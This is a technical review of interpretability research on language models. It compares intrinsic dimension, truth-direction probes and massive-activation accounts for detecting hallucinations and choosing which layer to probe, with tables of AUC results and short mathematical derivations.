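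On four question-answering datasets, without solved examples in the prompt, the refined score reached an average AUC of 0.746 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, compared with 0.694 for semantic entropy, 0.614 for a trained classifier and 0.540 for P(True). For the 13-billion-parameter model, local dimension reached 0.764 and semantic entropy 0.736. The lead was smaller when the prompt contained five solved examples. With those examples, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, local dimension scored 0.729 and semantic entropy 0.728 for the 7-billion model, and semantic entropy scored higher for the larger model.

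This method also requires choosing a layer. In Llama-2-7B, the average dimension of the answers rose and then fell over depth, and the AUC of the score followed a similar curve one or two layers later. Yin and colleagues therefore chose the layer just after the one with the highest total dimension. They suggest that the model first gathers enough information and then needs another layer or two to turn it into an indicator of truthfulness. They derived this rule from the curves for the same four datasets they report results on, so those results do not test it independently.

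In this study, correct answers have a lower dimension than incorrect ones within a layer, but detection works best near the layer where the average dimension of all answers is highest. Both findings can hold because the gap between the two groups can widen as their dimensions rise. For example, correct and incorrect answers might average 6 and 6.5 dimensions in an early layer, and 10 and 13 near the peak.

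A higher average dimension estimate alone would not improve detection. If every estimate in a layer doubled, the gap between correct and incorrect answers and the scatter would both double, and the AUC would stay the same. The gap must therefore grow relative to the scatter near the peak. Comparing answers also does not support the compression view, because it does not show that a signal improves as all the representations lose dimensions from one layer to the next.

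Dimension also tended to rise with accuracy during training. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to follow instructions on 756 tasks and checked it every 300 steps. On TriviaQA, dimension and accuracy both dipped at steps 600 and 1,800. Joshi and colleagues found the opposite association when they added solved examples to prompts, so whether dimension rises or falls with accuracy depends on what the researcher varies.

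### Four explanations for the middle layers

Anyone who trains a detector for hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported answers, must also choose a layer. The best one is usually in the middle, but its position changes with the model and the dataset. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) set out four possible reasons why middle layers do well, turned each into a rule for picking a layer, and compared the resulting detectors.

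| Proposed reason | Quantity measured | Layer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Rich and varied meaning | Effective rank, roughly the number of straight directions in use | Highest value |
| Features that suit the task | Detector's loss on validation answers, or the size or consistency of its gradients | Lowest loss, or highest value for the gradients |
| Compression of redundant information | Curvature of the path through the token vectors | Lowest value |
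| High information capacity | Intrinsic dimension over many answers, estimated with TwoNN | Highest value, or first effective peak |

Curvature measures compression only indirectly. It describes the tokens within a single text, whereas the intrinsic dimension here describes a cloud of answers. A text's path can be nearly straight while the cloud of answers has many dimensions. Wang and colleagues did not test compression directly, which would have meant choosing the layer with the lowest dimension or matrix entropy.

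They introduced the "first effective peak" themselves. They saw that the dimension curve often has one peak in the middle layers and a higher one near the output. They suggest that the first reflects abstract meaning, and that the second appears because the model brings back details of wording to predict the next token. This fits results from Cheng and colleagues, whose classifiers tended to regain some ability to identify the input's words after the first peak.

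The procedure needs no correctness labels:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of the answers' vectors at every layer with TwoNN.
2. List every layer whose dimension is higher than that of its neighbours, from the first layer to the last.
3. Look ahead $w$ layers from each of these peaks. Discard the peak if the dimension at the end of that stretch is higher than at the peak and has risen at every step since the layer just after it.
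4. Choose the earliest peak that remains, or the earliest of all if none does.

Take $w = 3$ and suppose the first eight layers have dimensions 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 15, 14 and 12. Layer 2 is a peak, but the next three values are 9, 11 and 13, so the procedure discards it as a bump on the way up. It keeps layer 6 because the dimension falls afterwards, and chooses that layer even if one near the output reaches 20.

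Wang and colleagues set $w$ to 7 for most models and to 3 for the smallest. With $w = 7$, the procedure usually discards a peak only after six rises in a row, so a single dip from noise can make it keep an early bump. However, they report that the results change little with $w$.

### How well the first peak chooses a layer

The detector in these experiments was a small neural network, not a linear probe. It can draw curved boundaries, so the layer where it works best may not be the one where a single direction most clearly separates correct from incorrect answers. For each question-answering dataset, Wang and colleagues trained the detector on 9,000 of the language model's own answers. They labelled an answer correct if it matched the reference exactly, and otherwise used another language model to judge it.

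Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept writing after answering, sometimes repeating or contradicting itself, until it reached the 30-token limit. Wang and colleagues therefore measured at both the last token of the output and the end of the first sentence. The AUCs below are from the end of the first sentence. TriviaQA and HotpotQA supply only a question, while the other datasets also supply a passage containing the answer.

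| Model | Dataset | First effective peak | Highest dimension | Lowest curvature | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | CoQA | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.862 |
| | SQuAD | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.863 | 0.887 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.829 | 0.772 | 0.812 | 0.829 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.878 | 0.807 | 0.829 | 0.873 |
| | PsiLoQA | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.924 |
| | Average | 0.875 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.875 |
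| Mistral-7B-Instruct | CoQA | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.843 |
| | SQuAD | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.878 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.881 | 0.818 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| | PsiLoQA | 0.921 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.922 |
| | Average | 0.869 | 0.840 | 0.864 | 0.866 |

These results count against the simplest version of the claim, that the signal is strongest where dimension is highest. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension gave a lower average than choosing the one with the lowest curvature, mainly because of HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where dimension often peaks very late in the network. Choosing the first effective peak avoids this problem and beats curvature by 0.020 on Llama and 0.005 on Mistral. The Mistral margin is too small to favour one explanation over the other.

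The other Llama models gave a similar ranking. At the end of the first sentence, the first peak averaged 0.858 for base Llama-3.1-8B, 0.834 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.786 for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.841, 0.811 and 0.769 for curvature. Wang and colleagues derived the rule from the dimension curves in their experiments, so the two summarization datasets are a useful further check. On those datasets, the first peak averaged 0.608 for Llama and 0.771 for Mistral, compared with 0.571 and 0.741 for curvature. The first peak led on both datasets, though Llama's detector was not much better than guessing under any rule.

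Choosing the layer by validation loss worked about as well as choosing the first peak in dimension on question answering, and worse on summarization. Validation loss requires training a detector at every layer, while the dimension rule requires only one. That one detector still needs labelled answers, so the rule saves computing time but not labels. For the 32 layers of Llama, the rule took about 10 seconds, compared with 30 for validation loss.

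Wang and colleagues ran one experiment with linear probes, testing the chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B and the three layers on either side. The chosen layer was the best of the seven on three of the five question-answering datasets and within 0.003 of the best on the other two. But the scores fluctuate from layer to layer. On PsiLoQA, the probe scored 0.885 at the chosen layer, 0.792 at the next and 0.856 at the one after that, a far larger swing than most of the differences between selection rules. Scores for probes of news article topic hardly varied across the seven layers, similar to the plateau Cheng and colleagues observed.

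Moving the token position from the end of the output to the end of the first sentence raised the average AUC on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.725 to 0.875, while the dimension at the selected layers did not change substantially. The height of a peak in dimension is therefore a poor indicator of the signal's strength, even though the peak can mark a good layer.

### Why more dimensions could help a classifier

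For the idea that richer representations are easier to separate, Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. It counts the ways in which a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two classes. For $N$ points in $m$ dimensions, with no special alignment such as three on a line, the number of possible divisions is

$$C(N, m) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

There are 16 ways to assign two labels to four points. If the points lie on a line, a single cut can produce 8 of them. On a plane, a straight line can produce 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. In three dimensions, a flat surface can produce all 16. For large sets of points, the chance that a flat surface can separate the labels rises sharply over a narrow range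 of dimensions. A random labelling of 1,000 points is almost never separable in 400 dimensions, has an even chance in 499, and is almost always separable in 600.

This gives a reason to prefer a layer that spreads its vectors out, but it does not show that such a layer encodes correctness better, because the theorem covers every possible labelling, including meaningless ones. In enough dimensions, a probe can perfectly separate its training examples by chance and still fail on new questions. This risk makes compression attractive when labels are scarce.

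Cover's theorem also depends on how many straight directions the points span, not on their intrinsic dimension. Four points on a curve that twists through three-dimensional space can be separated by a plane for all 16 ways of assigning them to two classes, although the curve has an intrinsic dimension of one. Effective rank is the criterion closest to the theorem, but it did worse than both curvature and highest dimension in the first-sentence tests, averaging 0.821 on Llama and 0.752 on Mistral. If the first peak of intrinsic dimension identifies good layers, Cover's theorem is probably not the main reason.

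### Retests of the local-dimension score

Dimension may help to choose a layer even if it is not a good way to judge an answer. Wang and colleagues reran Yin and colleagues' local-dimension score, with their rule of reading the layer after the maximum. The score averaged 0.530 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 on Mistral-7B-Instruct across the five question-answering datasets. The averages were 0.584 and 0.563 when the score was read at the end of the first sentence, while trained detectors at the first effective peak reached 0.875 and 0.869. Yin and colleagues had instead found that local dimension outperformed a trained classifier.

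The questions are unlikely to explain the decline, because both groups used TriviaQA, where the score was 0.771 for Llama-2-7B but only 0.499 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 0.555 at the end of the first sentence. The difference in how the groups labelled answers probably matters little, since Yin and colleagues still obtained 0.781 on TriviaQA when they replaced their word-overlap test with a model that judges meaning. The layer rule is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues report that the layer it selected often performed well below the best available one. If dimension in these newer models is highest near the output, a rule based on the overall maximum will select a layer that is too late.

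Cho and colleagues also retested local dimension on TruthfulQA and obtained AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.58. Their supervised method, which compares an answer's distance from the average correct answer with its distance from the average incorrect answer, scored 0.34 higher on average. In a separate comparison of features that need no labels, local dimension reached 0.547 on GPT-2, 0.578 on Mistral-7B and 0.590 on Llama-3.2-1B. The best supervised methods reached 0.757, 0.890 and 0.881 on the same models.

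This retest differs from the original study in ways that could each weaken the score. Yin and colleagues measured answers the model had written, whereas Cho and colleagues used teacher-forced answers. If incorrect answers have a high dimension because the model's own text departs from human language, the effect should largely disappear when the model has written neither the correct nor the incorrect answer. This is more likely on TruthfulQA, where the incorrect answers are common misconceptions that people often express in ordinary language. The low AUCs are therefore compatible with Yin and colleagues' explanation, but they are evidence against local dimension as a general sign of falsehood.

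Cho and colleagues also compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The original study scored only one answer per question, so correct answers came disproportionately from easy questions and incorrect ones from hard questions. The score could have succeeded partly by detecting difficulty or an unusual topic. Pairing answers to the same question rules this out, but it may also make the two answers' dimensions more alike, since the shared question tends to place both in the same part of the cloud. Scoring several of the model's own answers to each question, some correct and some incorrect, would separate the effect of authorship from that of difficulty.

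## The view that direction matters and dimension hardly does

On TruthfulQA, a score based on distances to the average correct and average incorrect answers far outperformed local dimension. Cho and colleagues think this works because correctness is a mean shift, meaning that correct and incorrect answers form clouds of much the same shape, displaced from each other along a few directions. If they are right, a classifier has to use an answer's position along those directions, and the dimension of the whole cloud makes little difference.

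### How many directions a probe needs

Cho and colleagues found the directions with partial least squares (PLS), which picks the direction along which the vectors vary most closely with the labels, removes what that direction accounts for, and repeats the search on what remains. These directions span the discriminative subspace. Unlike intrinsic dimension, the size of this subspace is the researcher's choice. Using the TruthfulQA answers, they tried sizes from 1 to 32 and trained a linear probe in each subspace. The table gives the probes' AUC on new questions for seven of their eleven models.

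| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.672 | 0.621 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.750 | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.769 | 0.741 | 0.700 | 0.673 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.842 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.876 | 0.849 |
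| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.939 |

All eleven models did best with 2 to 8 directions and worse with 32, although the loss in Qwen2.5-14B was only about 0.01. Cho and colleagues argue that if correctness were spread over many directions, adding more would not hurt performance. They infer that the extra directions carry variation unrelated to correctness, and that fitting this variation wastes the probe's limited labels.

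But limited labels alone could cause the decline. PLS fits its later directions partly to chance patterns in the training answers, so adding them can lower AUC even if some of them also reflect correctness. The peak shows how many useful directions PLS could learn from the labels, which may be fewer than the number that carry some signal. The peak also depends on the set-up. In a separate sweep of Qwen2-7B, the best number of directions was 12 on TruthfulQA, though only 0.005 better than 8, compared with 3 on SciQ (science exam questions), 5 on FEVER (claims to verify) and 2 on CommonsenseQA.

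The main probes, which Cho and colleagues describe as fitted to the full residual-stream vector, also scored 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the best subspace in nine of the eleven models. The paper gives no reason for the difference. Either the subspace leaves out something useful or the two experiments differed in some other way.

### Two averages in place of a trained probe

Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_i$ be the average vectors of the correct and incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues score an answer $x$ by

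$$\text{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert} + e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

An answer at distance 3 from the correct average and 4 from the incorrect one scores 0.73. The score passes 0.5 where the two distances are equal, and squaring the distances shows that this boundary is flat:

$$\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2 = 2\,x\cdot(\mu_c-\mu_i) + \lVert\mu_i\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

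The $\lVert x\rVert^2$ terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. This is a linear probe that needs no training, because its weights come from subtracting one average from the other.

In an eight-dimensional subspace, this rule came within 0.02 of the trained probe in all nine models tested, and fell below it only in Llama-3.2-3B (0.919 against 0.922). Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for the clouds' shape, never did better than plain distance. Cho and colleagues report that every geometric method they tried came within 0.02 of the probe, but in their own figures one of them, nearest convex hull, falls short by up to 0.05. This exception hardly weakens their argument, since nearest convex hull is a more elaborate rule than plain distance and did worse.

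They also looked for subgroups within each class. On Qwen2-7B, using two or three averages per class instead of one lowered the AUC from 0.913 to 0.886 and 0.897, respectively. Allowing each class its own shape raised it to 0.921, but this gain is much smaller than the variation of about 0.04 between rounds of testing. Both results are consistent with each class forming a single cluster, with one cluster shifted relative to the other.

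The shift is present before PLS selects any directions. Comparing distances to the averages in the full residual stream gave AUCs of 0.72 to 0.91, and projecting onto eight PLS directions before measuring distances raised them by 0.03 to 0.08. Every entry had to be rescaled to the same spread, because otherwise a few entries with large values dominate the distances. Without rescaling, the AUC for GPT-2 was 0.47.

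The subspace can need 2 to 8 dimensions even if correctness itself shifts the vectors along only one. The first PLS direction is the line between the two class averages, because covariance with a two-valued label is proportional to the difference between them. Accordingly, Cho and colleagues report scores for one PLS direction and for the averages in the full space that agree to the third decimal in all nine models. A linear probe with five directions still scores answers along a single line, since a weighted sum of five coordinates is also a weighted sum of the original entries. The additional directions allow a better choice of line. For example, if an answer's topic also shifts its vector along the line between the averages, the probe can use a second direction to estimate the topic and subtract its effect.

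### Squeezing the cloud without changing the signal

An invented example shows why dimension hardly matters when the classes differ by a shift in mean. Suppose both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and their means are 2 apart along the first direction. A probe that reads this direction has an AUC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$. Suppose the vectors also vary along 100 other directions unrelated to correctness, and a later layer reduces the spread along each of them to a hundredth of what it was. The vectors now lie almost on a line, but the AUC is still 0.92 because the probe doesn't read those 100 directions.

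If the layer instead halves the spread along the first direction and leaves the other 100 unchanged, the AUC rises to $\Phi(4/\sqrt{2}) = 0.998$. The cloud's dimension hardly changes, because only one of 101 directions has narrowed.

This assumes a probe that already has the right direction. The same example can show how much compression helps a probe that must estimate the direction from few labels. Suppose the researcher has $n$ labelled answers of each kind and uses the difference between their averages as the direction. Chance differences along the $d$ irrelevant directions, each with spread $\tau$, tilt the estimate, and the AUC on new answers is roughly

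$$\text{AUC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2 + d\tau^4/n}}\right)$$

With 100 irrelevant directions of spread 1 and 25 answers of each kind, the AUC is about 0.79. Halving the irrelevant spread raises it to 0.91. Reaching 0.91 without reducing the spread would take 400 answers of each kind, sixteen times as many. The spread enters the calculation to the fourth power because irrelevant variation both tilts the estimated direction and adds noise to every new answer scored along it.

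Real probes depend heavily on the number of labels. On Qwen2-7B, the rule based on two averages reached an AUC of 0.64 with 10 labels, 0.78 with 25, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. On GPT-2, 25 labels gave 0.69, which Cho and colleagues describe as 90 percent of the AUC with all the data. Since guessing already gives 0.5, 25 labels gave closer to 70 percent of the improvement over guessing that all the data gives. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) selects answers using the same kind of difference between averages, computed from fifty labelled examples.

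If compression has this effect inside language models, a probe should need fewer labels in layers of lower dimension, even when all the layers would give the same AUC with unlimited labels. Cho and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they varied the number of labels and the layer in separate experiments.

### The layer-by-dimension grid

Cho and colleagues varied both the layer and the dimension of the subspace in one model. With the dimension fixed at 5, AUC ranged from 0.52 at layer 0 to 0.92 at layer 23. With the layer fixed at 23, it ranged only from 0.86 with one dimension to 0.92 with five. These are relative gains of 77 and 7 percent, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the choice of layer matters eleven times as much as the choice of dimension. They do not name the model, but the best layer and its AUC match those for Mistral-7B.

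The best sizes lay between 2 and 8 at every depth, with a narrower range in early layers (3 to 4) than in late ones (4 to 8). The factor of eleven depends on including layer 0, where the probe performs close to chance, and would be smaller if the comparison were limited to the middle of the network.

The grid is good evidence that a probe needs few directions once it reads the right layer. It is much weaker evidence against the compression view, which concerns the intrinsic dimension of the cloud, not the size of the subspace a researcher picks. The cloud's dimension, the distance between the averages, and the spread around them all change from layer 0 to layer 23, and any of these changes could produce the gain between layers. The case for direction over dimension rests more on the mean shift and on the weak correlation between dimension and AUC.

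### A direction that fits one dataset

If correctness had a single direction, a probe trained on one set of questions should work on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. They also trained probes on several datasets together and tested them on a dataset left out of training.

| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested elsewhere | Trained jointly, tested elsewhere |
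|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone scored little better than chance on the other datasets, and worse than chance in Mistral-7B. The other datasets contain a readable signal, since probes trained on each of them scored 0.61 to 0.96 on new questions from the same dataset. Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction differs between datasets and that training on them jointly finds a direction that works for several.

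Joint training restored much of the AUC in the five larger models but hardly helped the GPT-2 models. Instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) may explain the difference rather than size, because only the larger models had it. Some of the gains may be smaller than the table shows. A separate breakdown by dataset gives Qwen2-1.5B an average of 0.65 after training on TruthfulQA alone, rather than the table's 0.53, which would cut its gain from 0.32 to 0.20.

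The size of the subspace affected transfer. After training on TruthfulQA, a Qwen2-7B probe using all 3,584 entries scored 0.50 on SciQ and 0.47 on CommonsenseQA, while one limited to five PLS directions scored 0.64 and 0.61. A probe with more directions can fit more peculiarities of the training set.

Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a collection of true and hallucinated answers with supporting passages. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and Cho and colleagues describe the two directions as essentially perpendicular (absolute cosine similarity 0.08). Perpendicular directions alone would suggest a score near 0.5, but the probe that scored 0.18 ranked most answers in reverse. The angle between two directions does not reflect how far the data spread along each. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a similarity measure that corrects for this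 and reports that it predicts almost all of the variation in transfer between domains ($R^2 = 0.98$).

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes generalized well across most domains but failed on lies told to please the user and on lies in settings that reverse the usual expectation of honesty. Training on all domains together restored strong performance. The paper proposes that a model contains both general truth directions and others that work only in particular domains. This is compatible with a mean shift on each dataset, but it implies that a direction found on one dataset is not the model's only truth direction.

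### Negation and the depth of truth

A probe can fail even on negations of the sentences it was trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models from the Llama and Gemma families, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their simplest task used sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a second used negations such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured at the full stop ending each sentence.

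Probes trained on the affirmative sentences were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. On the negated sentences, the same probes had an AUC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above every true one. From the middle layers on, they worked for both kinds of sentence.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that models represent truth along two directions. A general direction separates true from false sentences whether or not they contain "not", while a polarity direction separates affirmative sentences correctly and negated ones in reverse. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 and the general one 0.1. At layer 12, which the 2024 study analysed, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more. They conclude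 that the two-dimensional subspace is a passing stage in the computation, and that early probes respond to surface features such as polarity.

The AUC of 0 likely arises because the early probe detects whether the city and the country belong together. They belong together in true affirmative sentences and in false negated ones, so the probe would rank the negated sentences in reverse. Detecting "not" alone could not produce this result, because every sentence in the second test contains it. The middle layers would then combine the city-country match with the negation.

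*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a similar reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. These figures come from layer 14 of 28, so the reversal is still present halfway through this smaller model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, averaged over 16 models, the directions for detecting true and false statements are not exact opposites. A single axis from false to true therefore simplifies how models represent the two.

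The depth at which truth becomes readable also depends on the task. In the Llama model, probes were nearly perfect by the early to middle layers for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts. They improved much later for arithmetic, where the AUC for sums with one operation was still about 0.65 at layer 12. Counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities, also became readable late, and their AUC was only 0.82 at layer 25. Statements that listed two cities behaved like simple facts, perhaps because the model can check each city separately, but the probes already did worse with three. Harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

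A general loss of dimensions at one depth would not explain these differences by itself. The dimension curve could differ between tasks too, but Poulis and colleagues did not measure it. They did measure how much of the variance in the vectors lies along each probe's direction at layer 25:

| Task | Share of variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|
| Single fact | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | 13.6% |
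| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| Counting over two cities | 3.3% |
| Counting over five cities | 1.1% |
| Sum with one operation | 1.0% |
| Sum with three operations | 0.5% |

For sums with one operation, the probe did well on new examples even though 99 percent of the variance lay in other directions. Such a signal would barely affect a measure of the whole cloud of representations. But for simple facts, the difference between true and false accounts for much of the cloud's spread, so a growing signal could lower an entropy measure by concentrating variance in one direction.

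The prompt can also change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the ones found without the instruction. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions. A meaningless sentence of the same length, used in place of the question, changed the direction less. With the instructions, probes trained on one-operation sums classified simple facts perfectly at layer 25, up from an average AUC of 0.96 without them. But no prompt made probes trained on simple facts reliable on counting over longer lists.

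### When the model does not know the fact

Vicidomini argues that the number of directions needed depends on what the model has learned. The study covers 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters and uses pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one sentence's vector from the other's removes most of what the pair shares. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction along which these differences are largest, and the study uses labels only to decide which end of it means "true". The study uses the gap between this axis and a trained linear probe to measure how much truth information lies off the axis.

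| Statements given to Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pairs | Single axis | Trained probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts that the model can complete | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact, a set with many obscure facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model completed only 64 of 200 CounterFact prompts correctly. Vicidomini infers that the signal for a known fact concentrates along one direction and is weaker and more diffuse for an unknown fact. AUC clearly drops from common to obscure facts, but the gap changes by only 0.011, less than the sampling error of about 0.022 that the study reports for a single AUC with 250 pairs. The much wider gap for the mixed set comes from combining different kinds of statement, so it is weak evidence about knowledge.

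Comparisons between models give the idea mixed support. Vicidomini reports that within each family the gap narrows as models know more. The two Llama-3.2 models fit this pattern: the one that completed 36 percent of prompts had a gap of 0.141, and the one that completed 42 percent had a gap of 0.118. The two Granite models don't fit, because the one that completed more prompts had a slightly larger gap. The instruction-tuned Gemma model also completed fewer prompts than the base model, but its gap was smaller, at 0.007 compared with 0.098.

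The gap is also an odd measure of dimension, because the trained probe uses a single direction too. It measures how far the largest difference between true and false sentences lies from the direction that separates them best. A wide gap means that a researcher needs a better direction, but not necessarily more than one.

Removing the full stop at the end of each sentence made the answer word the last token and reduced the average gap over six models from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini attributes this apparent improvement to the axis picking up the difference between two words, which the model's input vectors already contain. A truth signal can therefore look one-dimensional because of which token the researcher reads it from.

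Vicidomini also fitted a separate axis to each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer. The axes pointed in different directions, but the pattern of angles between them was similar across models. The correlation was positive in all 91 comparisons between models and averaged 0.80 after correction for measurement noise. If truth directions vary this systematically with subject matter, a probe trained on one kind of question will be partly misaligned on another. That would explain the poor transfer from TruthfulQA and the benefit of joint training.

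## The view that measured compression is a by-product of very large activations

Matrix entropy measures how widely the token vectors of a single text spread across directions. It falls steeply in the middle layers of most language models. Skean and colleagues interpreted the fall as the model removing noise. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute it to a single token, whose vector grows so long that it outweighs all the others. They argue that this forces entropy down even if the other vectors stay as varied as before.

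### How one vector grows so long

Many models place a special token at the start of every text. Later tokens cannot influence it, so its vector at a given layer is the same for every text. In the early layers, a few entries of this vector become thousands of times larger than normal. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these massive activations as nearly constant values at fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token or on delimiters.

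*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces very large activations through Llama and Qwen models, counting each layer as two blocks, one for attention and one for the MLP. One or two early blocks add the extreme values. The values persist because each block can only add to the residual stream, and what later blocks add at those coordinates is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the output, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, block 14 of 72 adds the extreme values, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

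In Llama 2 7B, the jump occurs because the MLP in these blocks strongly amplifies one direction. If $h$ is a token's rescaled vector and $s$ is that direction, the MLP's output at an affected coordinate is roughly $\lambda (s \cdot h)^2$, with a very large $\lambda$. Only a token whose vector points along $s$ receives an enormous output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they jump together.

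The same token often attracts most of the model's attention. Each layer has several attention units, called heads. The weights that a head assigns at each position must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to their output. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

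### What one long vector does to entropy

Suppose a text has ten tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular. Each direction has a share of 0.1, so the entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). If the first vector's length increases to 100, its squared length is 10,000, while the squared lengths of the other nine add up to 9. Its direction then has a share of 0.9991, and the entropy falls to about 0.009 nats. With a length of 10, the entropy would be 0.47 nats.

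The other nine vectors have not changed, so a probe that reads the last one gets the same input as before and has the same AUC. If a researcher leaves out the first token, the entropy is 2.20 nats in both cases.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector, $M$ its squared length, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the other vectors $x_i$. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$, and let $\alpha$ be the share of $R$ that lies along $x_0$. Then the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ satisfies

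$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert x_i\rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

The proof uses the sum of the squared projections of all tokens onto a direction. By definition, $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value of this sum over all directions. The direction of $x_0$ gives $M + \alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$.

Dividing by $M + R$ gives a minimum share for the leading direction. With $c = M/R$, that share is at least $p = (c+\alpha)/(c+1)$. Entropy is highest when the remaining directions divide the rest evenly, which gives the bound

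$$H(X) \leq -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

where $r$ is the number of directions with a non-zero share. In the ten-token example, $c$ is 1,111 and $\alpha$ is 0, and the bound equals the actual entropy because the nine other directions have equal shares. In Pythia-410M, the bound and the measured entropy nearly coincide in the middle layers. There $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$, so the length of the first vector accounts for the compression, and the alignment of the other tokens with it contributes little.

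Only the ratio $c$ matters, so the first vector does not have to grow. In Gemma 7B, for example, it is long from the start and the other vectors shrink. The theorem assumes one massive vector, but real models can have several. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that with a few such vectors, most of the text's spread would still lie along a few directions.

### The correlation and the ablation

To test the account, the researchers ran six models on about 7,500 school mathematics problems and recorded how the length of the first token's vector and the entropy changed from each layer to the next. The correlation between the two changes averaged −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. The correlation between the vector's length and attention sinks was weaker, at 0.58. In each model, the vector's length jumped at the same layer for every text. In Pythia, the long vector, the sinks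 and the low entropy all appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000.

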